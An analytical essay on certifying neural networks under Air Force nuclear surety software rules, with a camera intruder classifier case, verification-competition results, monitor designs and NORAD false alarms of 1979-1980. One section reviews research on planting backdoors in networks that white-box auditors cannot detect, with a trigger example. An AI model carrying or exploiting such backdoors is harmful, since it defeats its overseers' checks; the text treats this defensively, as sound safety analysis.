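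In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their wording is narrower than the posture review's because it covers only the decision, not the information used to make it. Either country could use machine learning throughout its warning system without contradicting the statement, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

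## How the software criteria would treat a trained neural network

The Air Force's software manual does not mention machine learning, neural networks or artificial intelligence, although it is the public surety text where one would most expect rules on them. The planned new edition may change this. Until it appears, the Safety Center would have to judge a neural network by criteria written for conventional programs.

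A neural network with fixed parameters can meet most of the rules about how a program runs, but it fails the rules meant to let reviewers work out from the code why the program behaves as it does. Testing, mathematical proof and inspection can each make up for only part of that failure.

### A small network as a test case

Suppose a camera at a nuclear weapon storage site produces black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, and a neural network labels each image "intruder" or "clear". The Air Force's criteria already cover security software developed for such a site.

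The network has 32 hidden units. Each one multiplies the 4,096 pixel values by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. A final unit combines the 32 results in the same way, and a positive total means "intruder". The hidden units need 32 × 4,096 weights and 32 constants, and the final unit needs 32 weights and one constant, for a total of 131,137 parameters.

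The engineers trained the network on recorded images and froze its parameters. They wrote the operational program in C, as a short loop that does the arithmetic for each new image. Some criteria apply only to software that affects critical signals, so the table's entries for those criteria are for a hypothetical similar network in a weapon control system.

| Criterion | Paragraph | Verdict | Reason |
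|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 8.4 | Met | The instructions and parameters stay fixed |
| Deterministic execution | 8.16.2 | Met | The loop performs the same steps in the same order for every image |
| Ada, C or C++ only | 9.2.2 | Met | The operational program is in C |
| Fixed memory | 8.15.5, 9.2.5 | Met | The network always needs the same amount |
| No unused code | 8.15.1 | Met | Every statement has a use |
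| Reviewed third-party code | 8.2.9 | Met | The engineers wrote the loop and trained the network themselves |
| No general-purpose computer affecting critical signals | 9.6.2 | Met | The program fits on a small embedded processor |
| Protected supply of tools | 8.2.10, 8.2.11 | Unclear | The rule concerns compilers, not training software or data |
| Detection of software faults | 8.10.5 | Unclear | A wrong label may not count as a fault |
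| Intelligible source, including generated code | 4.4.3.1 | Not met | Reviewers can read the loop but cannot interpret the parameters |
| Requirements traced to the smallest unit | 8.2.1.1 | Not met | No part of the network corresponds to a single requirement |
| Design broken down by function | 8.2.7 | Not met | Every hidden unit can contribute to every label |

### Rules the network can meet

The Department of the Air Force forbids software that can modify its own instructions or those of another application. A network that kept learning at the site might still comply, because it would change its parameters rather than its instructions. But it would break the rule that units may field only the certified configuration, since its first adjustment would make it differ from the certified copy. Freezing the parameters avoids both problems. If the program stores them as constants, the processor's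 memory protection must make them read-only.

The explicit ban on non-deterministic execution covers only software that cancels critical signals or issues safing commands. It rules out, for example, assigning work to processor cores while the program runs and any algorithm that uses random execution. The simple loop would comply even with this ban, but a larger network that spreads its arithmetic across a graphics processor's many cores would have more difficulty.

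The same parameters can still give different answers on different hardware, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of operations affects the rounding. An image whose final total is almost zero could be classified as "intruder" on one processor and "clear" on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, had to allow for such differences when checking results in a contest for software that proves statements about networks. The differences are a good reason to apply the Air Force's existing rule that moving certified software to a different processor calls for new verification.

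The language rule is a limited obstacle. Engineers usually train networks in Python, but the training program does not have to run in the weapon system. They may not install the Python environment in the weapon system or use just-in-time compilation there, which produces machine instructions while the program is running. The Department of the Air Force rejects this kind of compilation because the instructions can vary from one run to the next.

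At one byte per parameter, the example network takes up about 131 kilobytes. A network that needed a server with an ordinary operating system could not be used in a component that affects critical signals. The Department of the Air Force advises using general-purpose computers only for limited purposes, such as test equipment and checking security credentials.

Developers may use open source or commercial code only if they can get the source and have reviewed it as thoroughly as certification requires. Writing a short loop is therefore much easier than certifying a general machine learning library, which would also contain much unused code. A downloaded pretrained model would probably fail this rule, because developers could not review it comparably even with all its parameters.

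### Rules the network fails

Under the Department of the Air Force's guidelines, the verification team should find all source code, including code generated by a tool, "intelligible and easily audited". A reviewer could understand the example's loop within an hour, but the loop shows only that the program multiplies and adds. Which images the program classifies as intruders depends on the 131,137 numbers.

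The criteria count data such as a network's parameters as software, so a program office could not take the parameters outside the criteria by arguing that they are data, not source code. That argument might help with individual clauses, which use narrower words such as "source code" and "instructions". But engineers can keep the parameters in a separate file or write the same numbers into the C program as a long list, and the verdict should not depend on which they choose.

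The clause on intelligible code uses "should", so the Safety Center has some room for judgment. But the program office must give the verification team enough data to determine compliance "conclusively", and parameters that nobody can interpret do not seem to meet that requirement.

Tracing is a problem because the developer must connect each safety requirement to the lowest unit of the software, typically a function. A conventional detector might have one function for ignoring small animals and another for handling headlights, but the network has no such parts. The developer could trace every requirement to the one function that contains the loop, though a reviewer would learn nothing from this.

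The requirements must be complete, correct and verifiable. Engineers can set a reasonable aim, such as "detect every intruder and ignore animals", but they cannot turn it into a complete rule about pixel values, which is largely why they would train a network.

Two of the verdicts are unclear because the Air Force wrote the rules for other problems. Software must detect faults that could affect a critical signal, and a program can easily check whether someone has altered its parameters. But the network can mislabel an image even when every step of the program works as designed, and the Air Force does not say whether such an error counts as a fault.

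The Air Force does not certify compilers, but it requires developers to acquire them in a way that keeps malicious code out. One accepted way is a "blind buy", in which the supplier cannot tell that the customer is developing a nuclear weapon system. Training software has a similar role, since it turns examples into a working detector, but the rule describes compilers as translating source code into machine code, which training software does not do. The training images are even harder to fit into the rule, because pictures of a weapon storage site reveal their purpose to anyone who handles them. A cautious program office would apply the rule to the training software and strictly control access to the images.

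The program office should therefore seek deviations for the "unclear" criteria as well as the "not met" ones.

### What retraining triggers

Retraining a network changes the software, even if the C program stays the same. The program office would have to submit a new impact statement, and software that originally needed independent verification would normally need it again. The Department of the Air Force also requires developers to put every change through the same complete testing process as the original code. The exemption for changed test limits in test equipment does not cover retraining.

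When ordinary software is updated, reviewers can compare the two versions and concentrate on the changed lines and whatever interacts with them. Retraining a neural network, even on a few additional images, may change nearly all its parameters, and reviewers can infer little about a change's effect from its size. They would have no unchanged part to set aside, so verifying each retrained network could take almost as much work as verifying the original.

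The usual bit-for-bit comparison would also show less than it does for conventional software. If the verification team compiled the loop with the developer's parameters, the result would match the delivered program, but the match would not show how the developer obtained the parameters. To check that, the team would have to repeat the training and get the same parameters, which requires the same images in the same order, the same random starting values and usually the same hardware. A developer can arrange this for a small network, but has to plan for it from the start.

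### What testing can cover

The Department of the Air Force prefers to find unused code with statement coverage testing, which records the statements that run during a set of tests. To reach every part of a conventional detector, testers need an image with an animal, another with headlights and so on. A neural network can reach 100 percent coverage with a single image, because processing that image can run every statement in the network's loop.

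The set of hidden units that output zero changes from image to image. With 32 units, there are up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Within each combination, the network is just a weighted sum of the pixels, so each is rather like a separate path through a conventional program. A million test images could reach at most 0.02 percent of the combinations, though some may never occur with real images.

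Testing every image is impossible. An image has 4,096 pixels of eight bits each, or 32,768 bits, so there are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible images, a number with 9,865 digits. A computer testing a billion images per second for a century would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸, a number with 19 digits.

Nobody could test a conventional image program on every input either, but a reviewer might see from its code that the result depends only on how many pixels exceed a certain brightness. The team could then test all 4,097 possible counts, from zero to 4,096. Reviewers usually can't find a simplification like this by reading the network's parameters.

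The Air Force accepts exhaustive testing in place of a design restriction in one case. Wear-leveling is a technique that moves data around in flash memory so that no part wears out too soon. The Air Force generally forbids it for data that directly affect software handling critical signals, but a developer may use it after testing every possible combination of addresses.

A program office could propose exhaustive testing for a network with very few inputs. Three eight-bit sensor readings, for example, have about 16.8 million possible combinations, which a computer can test quickly. The developer could then store the network's outputs in a table and use the table in the weapon system instead of the network, since the table would probably be easier to certify.

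### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification software can prove a statement about a whole set of images without testing each one. The statement is usually that a neural network will give an image the same label if no pixel changes by more than a certain amount.

The software does this by calculating with ranges. If *a* is between 1 and 2 and *b* is between 0 and 1, then 2*a* − *b* must be between 1 and 4. The software carries such ranges through the network. If the whole range for the final total is above zero, the label is always "intruder".

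Simple range arithmetic often gives ranges that are too wide, because it does not account for how quantities depend on each other. If *x* is between 0 and 1, for instance, it puts *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although the answer is always zero. The leading tools track more of these relationships. When that is not enough, they divide the problem into smaller cases, which can take a very long time.

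Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, whose organizers presented the results in July. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. "Solved" means that it either proved the statement or found a counterexample, an input for which the statement is false. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the winner:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
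|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | About 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone is not the main obstacle. VGG-16 has about a thousand times as many parameters as the camera network, and the winner proved all 18 statements about it. Some allowed a change to only one pixel, while others allowed small changes to every pixel. The vision transformers are far smaller than VGG-16 but use more complicated operations, and the winner left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved.

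Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is hard to weigh because the benchmark's designers had mostly removed cases with known counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might not expose a faulty tool. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

The designers of several benchmarks also removed images that a simple method could handle, so the table does not show how often a proof succeeds for an ordinary image. A better guide is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove that small changes will not alter the label. Ladner and colleagues report this figure for networks that engineers had trained specifically to make such proofs possible:

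- On TinyImageNet, whose color images are 64 by 64 pixels and fall into 200 categories, the two networks classified about 42 percent of images correctly. Certified accuracy was about 28 percent, for changes of one brightness step.
- On CIFAR-10, with smaller images and ten categories, the better of two networks classified 84 percent correctly. Certified accuracy was 66 percent, for changes of two steps.

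A detector with only two labels might do better, but the team would still need another form of evidence for every image without a proof.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, and a tool with a late programming error did so 955 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such failures, although two developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

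The Department of the Air Force does not certify test software, but it says that developers' tools should be mature, and it would be hard to claim that a tool that new is mature. The competition's organizers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that another program can check. A verification team would then need to trust only the checking program, which could be much simpler than the tool itself.

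A more basic limitation is that these proofs cover only images nearly identical to a recorded one. If each pixel's value in a camera image may change by one step up or down, a single proof can cover about 10¹⁹⁵⁴ images, far more than any test could. But it shows only that the network gives them all the same label as the original. A new image of an intruder in the rain will differ from every recorded image by much more than one step, so the proof doesn't cover it.

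Networks with a few meaningful inputs are easier to reason about. The ACAS Xu networks take five measurements of the aircraft's situation, and engineers can state what advice a network should give for large ranges of them. A program office that wants strong proofs should therefore consider giving a network measured quantities, such as an object's size and speed, instead of raw pixels. The software that makes the measurements would then need its own verification.

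### Whether inspection can find planted behavior

An NSCCA team has to search for sabotage as well as mistakes. A saboteur could train a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, into the camera network. For example, the network might output the label "clear" when an intruder's jacket has a particular pattern.

According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), a "black-box" auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while a "white-box" auditor has every parameter and the training data. A nuclear verification team should have white-box access.

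In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors could escape both kinds of auditor if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their black-box method works for any type of model and uses a digital signature as the trigger. An auditor without the secret key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature. The method is less of a threat to a white-box team, which could notice the part of the software that checks signatures.

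Their white-box proof was much narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Training adjusts an ordinary network's weights to fit data, and nobody has an exact formula for the resulting distribution.

Later work has weakened that reassurance. Kalavasis and colleagues found a way to plant undetectable backdoors in any neural network by scrambling the program so thoroughly that nobody can understand it. The technique is still impractical, and the Air Force's rule on intelligible code would exclude a program scrambled this way.

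*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to a large class of networks with many layers. In its construction, sabotaged networks have almost the same statistical distribution as honestly trained ones, so even an auditor with every weight and unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether a given network was sabotaged.

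The backdoor lets its owner start from any input and find a very different one that produces nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently, even with full access to the network's parameters. The backdoor does not necessarily let its owner choose the label of any image, and the proof does not cover every network.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) deals with modern networks but relies partly on experiments. In those experiments, defenses that examine a network's parameters failed to counter the paper's backdoor. The paper includes a proof for an idealized case but does not prove full white-box undetectability for real trained networks.

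These papers study attacks designed to avoid detection, so inspection may still catch a careless saboteur. But finding nothing suspicious in a network's parameters is only weak evidence that a skilled saboteur has not altered them, and an NSCCA has to guard against skilled saboteurs.

Control over training would probably give better protection. The attacks assume that the saboteur trains the network or can alter its parameters. If a separate team retrained the network, using images and software it had checked and its own random starting values, a saboteur at the original developer would have to work through the images or the training program, which people can at least examine. The new team could not also be the verification team, because it would then be verifying software it had helped develop.

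### A certified monitor around the network

A design is most likely to pass if nuclear safety does not depend on the network's answers. The software manual's "keep alive" device, which switches off a critical function when regular messages stop, is a useful model. The Department of the Air Force says such a device can easily meet the safety requirements and reduces the need to prove that more complicated software, such as an operating system, is reliable. The manual recommends the device for prearm consent and authorization. Using it with a neural network would extend the idea.

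A keep-alive device reacts when signals stop, but a faulty network may keep sending wrong answers at the normal rate. The monitor must therefore also limit the effect an answer can have.

At the storage site, the network could run on its own processor and send a coded message for each image. A monitor with simple, hand-written rules would receive these messages along with the signal from an infrared beam across the entrance. It would raise the alarm if:

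- someone interrupts the beam, whatever the network's label;
- the network's label is "intruder";
- a message from the network is late or has an invalid format.

The network could then add an alarm but never cancel one. If a backdoor made it label an intruder "clear", the beam would still work. This arrangement would produce more false alarms. The program office also could not count the network as a safeguard in its risk assessment, so the beam and the monitor would have to provide adequate protection without it.

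In a weapon control system, the network should be able to block a release but never authorize one. Suppose the monitor allows a release only if the crew has consented, all the conventional checks have passed and the network has not blocked it. A network that wrongly blocked a release once in a thousand missions would make the weapon less reliable but could not cause an unauthorized release. The closest precedent in the current criteria is the NSATE exemption for navigation data that can only block a launch or release.

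The monitor would need full verification, at the NSCCA level if it affects a critical signal. It should not share memory with the network, and it must check every bit of each incoming message. If the monitor were nuclear critical, the network could not receive continuous updates.

A monitor does not automatically exempt the camera network from verification. The Safety Center could still ask for an NSATE because the network contributes to the site's security. But the program office could offer the monitor as a compensatory measure when it applied for deviations from the rules on intelligible code and tracing.

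In its machine learning handbook, the European space standards organization ECSS (2024) describes a similar idea, a "safety cage" with processes running in parallel, and distinguishes warning states from catastrophic ones. A designer could use the warning states to act before the network's output became dangerous. To meet the nuclear criteria, the rules defining those states would have to be simple enough for reviewers to check.

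### Aviation guidance

Aviation regulators and manufacturers have dealt with learned components more directly than the nuclear software manual does. AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020), from an aerospace industry research group, discussed the difficulties of certifying machine learning in safety-critical applications. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on using formal methods for "learning assurance", in which developers provide evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. Collins also supplied the 2026 verification competition with networks that estimate how much useful life an aircraft component has left. Entrants had to prove, among other things, that an estimate stays stable when sensor readings vary, moves in the right direction as readings change, and stays within an expected range under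 given conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, according to Ladner and colleagues. The nuclear criteria have no equivalent rules for training data or a trained model's behavior. A program office could use the aviation methods to support a request for a deviation, after checking for newer guidance, but civil aviation approval would not replace the Air Force's search for sabotage.

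## Whether surety methods would suit a missile warning classifier

The Air Force's software criteria assume that a weapon system can usually fail safely by doing nothing, but a missile warning system can't fail safely that way. If the Department of Defense extended the criteria to a neural network that decides whether an infrared event is a missile, some of the methods would be useful, but the department would have to base them on a different idea of safety.

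### Why silence is not safe

Under chapter 7 of the Department of the Air Force's software manual, a lost critical signal is generally a reliability problem, not a safety one. A warning classifier, however, has no safe state to return to. If it reports an attack that isn't happening, leaders might order a strike, and if it misses a real one, bombers and command posts may not escape in time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes less. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by US Senators Hart and Goldwater, called the balance between missing launches and flooding the system with irrelevant reports "a continuing problem". AI could make both kinds of error more likely, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace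 Research Institute (SIPRI).

The difference matters as soon as a designer adds a safeguard. A second lock on a weapon makes an unauthorized launch less likely, at some cost in reliability. In a warning system, the same step makes a missed attack more likely. Suppose that an infrared sensor and a radar each miss 1 percent of launches, and that each raises one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how the system combines them:

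| Rule for declaring a launch | Missed launches | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 1 in 10,000 | About two a year |
| Both sensors must agree | About 1 in 50 | About one in 26,000 years |

The figures are invented to illustrate a real trade-off. Someone applying weapon-safety logic would require both sensors to agree and treat the extra missed launches as a reliability problem. In practice, officers can weigh partial evidence instead of following either rule.

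The closest equivalent to a safe state would be an output that means "not working", clearly different from "no missiles". A simple monitor could send it whenever the classifier stopped responding, and officers would know to rely on other sensors. This would help only with failures the monitor could recognize. During a crisis, officers might also interpret a sudden loss of warning data as the start of an attack.

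### How much evidence a limit would need

A missile warning classifier would need separate numerical limits for false alarms and missed launches, because both errors are dangerous. Testing can provide evidence that the classifier meets those limits, but it takes a lot of data.

If a classifier misses a fraction *p* of launches, the chance that it detects *n* independent launches in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it detects all *n*, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5 percent. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Testers therefore need about 300 launches without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent.

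The calculation for false alarms is similar. If they occur at random at a rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), and the upper bound on *r* after *T* years without a false alarm is about 3/*T*. Demonstrating a limit of one per century would therefore require about 300 system-years without a false alarm. A system-year is one complete warning system operating for a year in representative conditions. A single failure would raise either requirement to about 475.

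Meeting the limit of one false alarm per century would be a large improvement on the past. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and early October 1980, none of them caused by an attack. If each counts as a false alarm, the rate was more than two a year.

Test launches may look easy to find. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*, written when General John Piotrowski led the command, reports that the Missile Warning Center received data on up to 600 real launches a year. At that rate, 300 launches would take six months. But the calculation depends on several assumptions:

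- **The trials are independent.** Fifty launches of one missile type from the same site in clear weather are closer to one trial than to fifty. Likewise, 300 copies of a classifier watching the same sky for a year do not provide 300 system-years, because one unusual glint of sunlight could fool them all.
- **The software stays the same.** Retraining creates a new classifier, which has to build its own record. Engineers can replay old recordings to speed this up, but recordings used in training no longer count as a fair test.
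- **The tests resemble the real event.** Most launches in peacetime involve one or a few missiles. A large attack could involve hundreds, along with jamming and nuclear explosions.

A real attack would probably violate the last assumption. An attacker can choose the time, weather, flight paths and decoys most likely to defeat the classifier, so its average performance on ordinary launches is a poor guide to its performance in an attack. If errors were independent, a classifier with a 1 percent miss rate would miss about two missiles in a raid of 200, which would hardly matter. But a shared cause such as jamming could make it miss all of them. Testers would then have to treat the whole raid as a single trial, and they have no real examples of such raids.

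Even if a classifier met the false alarm limit, officers would need other evidence before believing its warnings. If the chance of a real attack were one in 1,000 per year, a classifier that caught every attack and raised one false alarm per century would give ten false warnings for every real one.

### The test scenario of November 1979

NORAD's most serious false warnings came from ordinary equipment and procedures, so they show what surety methods can catch when the software has no neural network.

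On November 9, 1979, a technician mistakenly put a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have tracked them detected nothing. The warning satellites were also working normally and showed no launches.

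The Pentagon's command center and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly. Officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. In that time, air defense aircraft scrambled and the national emergency airborne command post took off, but no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

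The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports in a headline that eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's timing. If the headline is right, NORAD took longer to recognize the error than Brown told the President.

The surety rules on test software might have prevented the incident. The Department of the Air Force recommends an NSATE for software that replaces a weapon system component and simulates its actions, and for software that prevents unauthorized critical signals during tests. A team applying the same rules to missile warning would have asked what kept a simulated attack off the live display.

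The rule that each type of data needs its own bit patterns could also have helped, if simulated launches had carried different codes from real ones and the live computers had rejected the simulated codes. However, this would make tests less realistic, because the software would no longer handle simulated data exactly like real data. Comparing the program bit for bit with its certified version would not have caught the error, because the program was working as intended.

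Brown reported that the military had banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. NORAD later acquired a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The facility was functionally equivalent to the live system, so engineers could develop and stress-test software without using the computers that warned of an attack.

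### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would appear. In 1980 a chip that GAO later priced at 46 cents began randomly changing some of the zeros to twos.

The first sign came on May 28, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. At nearly the same time, a display at the Pentagon's alternate command center showed 9,000. The displays were so brief that nobody raised an alert. Stray twos do not obviously explain the 9,000, so the public account of the fault may be incomplete.

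At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later the number jumped. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared but later showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 that had supposedly landed. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

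NORAD's own display stayed clear because its data arrived by another route. The command then installed a software change to stop the false messages and ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. On June 6 the fault returned, the change failed to stop the false messages, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and gave up some displays that helped with detailed attack assessment.

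Signal tracing would probably have exposed the weakness in advance. The chip was in a multiplexer, which formatted results into messages but did no analysis, so engineers could easily have considered it unimportant. It would still have counted as critical under the Air Force's test for such signals, because it could change a message harmfully without the receiver noticing. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending, so it could not notice the error.

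The rules on bit patterns address the same weakness. In common computer codes, the characters 0 and 2 differ by only one bit, too few to satisfy the Air Force's rule on two-bit errors. The rule is hard to apply to a missile count, which has to allow many different numbers. Protecting the entire message is more practical, and NORAD did so with a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a short number from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. The sender has to calculate the number before the message reaches any device that might corrupt it, or the check will confirm the corrupted version.

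The Air Force also expects weapon software to allow only permitted changes of state. A similar rule for warning software would have rejected the 220 missiles reported as having landed without first appearing in flight.

NORAD made several other changes:

- The line-check message now reported only the state of the connection, and had no field for a number of missiles.
- A new display showed NORAD what it was sending, and an alarm sounded if a real warning went out.
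- Strategic Air Command's duty officer would normally compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

*3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura 1980), describes a similar procedural change, which made the command wait for NORAD's confidence assessment or direct sensor data. Despite these changes, false events were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

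### Errors of interpretation

Surety methods would have done little to address the causes of two of the four threat assessment conferences. In both cases, the sensors detected real objects, and the error was in what the system inferred from them. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon tracked a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and reported a missile launch and a predicted impact. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines during training, and one seemed to have a possible impact point in the United States.

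A learned classifier would mostly make mistakes of this kind. GAO concluded that such errors could happen again because nobody can build a system that covers every exception. A network trained on many falling rocket bodies might well have handled the first case better than the 1979 software did, but engineers would have to show this by testing. Independent verifiers could check the tests, but they could not derive the right answer for a new object from the code.

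These mistakes might also be harder for people to notice. In June 1980, officers rejected the warnings because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and the displays at different command posts did not match. If every command post relied on the same classifier, a false warning could appear at all of them at once, with plausible numbers and flight paths.

### Which methods would carry over

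The methods that protect the software and its messages would mostly apply to missile warning, but those that depend on a safe state or on a human starting the process would not.

| Method | Useful for a warning classifier? | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | Yes | The team needs its own recordings of launches and clutter |
| Search for sabotage | Yes, with weaker results | The search must include the training data |
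| Locked configurations | Yes | The office needs a planned way to retrain and retest |
| Signal tracing | Yes | The trace runs from the sensor to the decision-maker |
| Return to a safe state | No | Both silence and a warning can be dangerous |
| Priority for safing commands | No | No warning message is always the safe one |
| Human intent before every critical signal | No | The process starts with an event in the sky |

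Independent verification might be even more valuable for a classifier than for ordinary software. The ban on sharing test methods with the developer serves much the same purpose as keeping test data out of training in machine learning. If verifiers told the developer which recordings the network had misclassified, the developer could train on those recordings and pass the next test without making the network better at classifying new ones.

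Anyone checking for sabotage would have to consider foreign governments as well as insiders. A country that knew its missile tests were used to train American classifiers could give the test missiles an unusual feature, then leave it out in a real attack. It could do this without access to American computers. Guarding against insiders would still require strict control over training.

Locking the configuration would prevent unreviewed changes, but a warning classifier that nobody updates could become less accurate as other countries introduce new missiles, even if its software has no faults. Weapon control rarely has this problem, because a bomb's prearm message can stay the same for decades.

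### Proposals for AI in nuclear command and control

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, such as one in 10 million per year. They borrow the approach from civil nuclear power. In 1986 the US regulator set a goal that reactor accidents should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. Designers could choose how to meet such a goal. Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree on similar goals for nuclear command systems, whether or not those systems use AI.

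Nobody could demonstrate an accident risk of one in 10 million per year by observation, since it would take about 30 million system-years without an accident. Saltini and Pan suggest an event tree, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an accident. Suppose false threat data appears once a year, automatic checks miss one such error in 100, officers miss one in 100 of the remainder, and leaders act on one in 1,000 of those. The risk is then one in 10 million per year. But if the officers check the warning against a display that relies on the same classifier, their review may add almost nothing, which would raise the risk to about one in 100,000 per year. There is also no good data on how often leaders would act on a false warning.

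The proposed limit covers only accidental launches. A classifier that never reported anything would meet that limit because it would cause no false warnings, so a warning system would need a separate limit for missed attacks.

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, proposes a common way of assessing risk instead of a single limit. Defense and energy officials would write the framework together, and the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would apply it. Evaluators would test AI systems on data similar to what they would receive in service, with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate attacks on the systems. The memo recommends giving the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a role in the Nuclear Weapons Council.

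The same memo states that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, but it does not name a system or say whether the AI learned from data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing warning systems as "semi-automated", which could also mean ordinary software with fixed rules.

Other proposals are broader. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every country with nuclear weapons to review its nuclear systems, taking account of AI. Lin (2025) recommends that countries limit their own use of AI, partly because international restrictions would be hard to verify, but also sees ways AI could improve nuclear surety. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks for legal safeguards in the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization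 act. Neither Saltini and Pan nor the Federation of American Scientists suggests simply extending the Air Force's software criteria to missile warning, and its lack of a safe state is a good reason not to.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that delays from certification could leave crews with an old classifier while other countries deploy new missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that upgrades to warning systems typically took five to seven years from concept to operation, and that the computers were often functionally obsolete by then. They blamed government purchasing rules and wanted an exemption for warning systems.

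GAO examined the same computer program and disagreed about the cause of the delay. Buying the computers had taken a normal 34 months, but the whole project was on course to take 155 months instead of the typical 64. GAO attributed this to fragmented management and an order to use unsuitable standard computers. Rules are therefore not always the reason a project is slow, although an NSCCA would certainly add work. The failed software change of June 1980 also shows that a quick fix can leave the original problem in place. One way to reduce the delay would be to run a new classifier alongside the old one, keeping its output hidden from crews while it builds up a test record.

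Publishing a detailed certificate would be a problem because it could show an attacker which launches the classifier tends to miss. The Air Force already publishes some of its limits for weapon systems and withholds others, and it could do the same for missile warning. The public and other countries would then have to trust that the reviewers had done their work, so secret certification would do more to improve the software than to reassure a rival.

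Certification could also create false confidence. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the command system may give leaders too much confidence in the information they receive. An official certificate might make this worse, especially if officers did not know that the tests had covered only single launches. Saltini and Pan reply that a promise of human control can itself create an illusion of safety, and that even a failed attempt to calculate the risk would be worthwhile because it would show how little such a promise guarantees. That is a good argument for doing the analysis but a weaker one for issuing a certificate, unless the certificate states the conditions in which the classifier is untested.

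The record offers real support for the view that human review is enough protection. People recognized the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 before anyone ordered a strike, and Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked. Brown drew a similar lesson from the 1979 incident, praising a design that let human judgment override computer mistakes.

By June 1980, however, Brown was telling Carter that the situation was "very serious", and he worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was disturbed by what he called "complacency" about false alerts. Strategic Air Command had also twice started its bombers' engines before anyone had resolved the warnings. It could reverse this precaution, but in a crisis the Soviet Union might have seen it as preparation for an attack.

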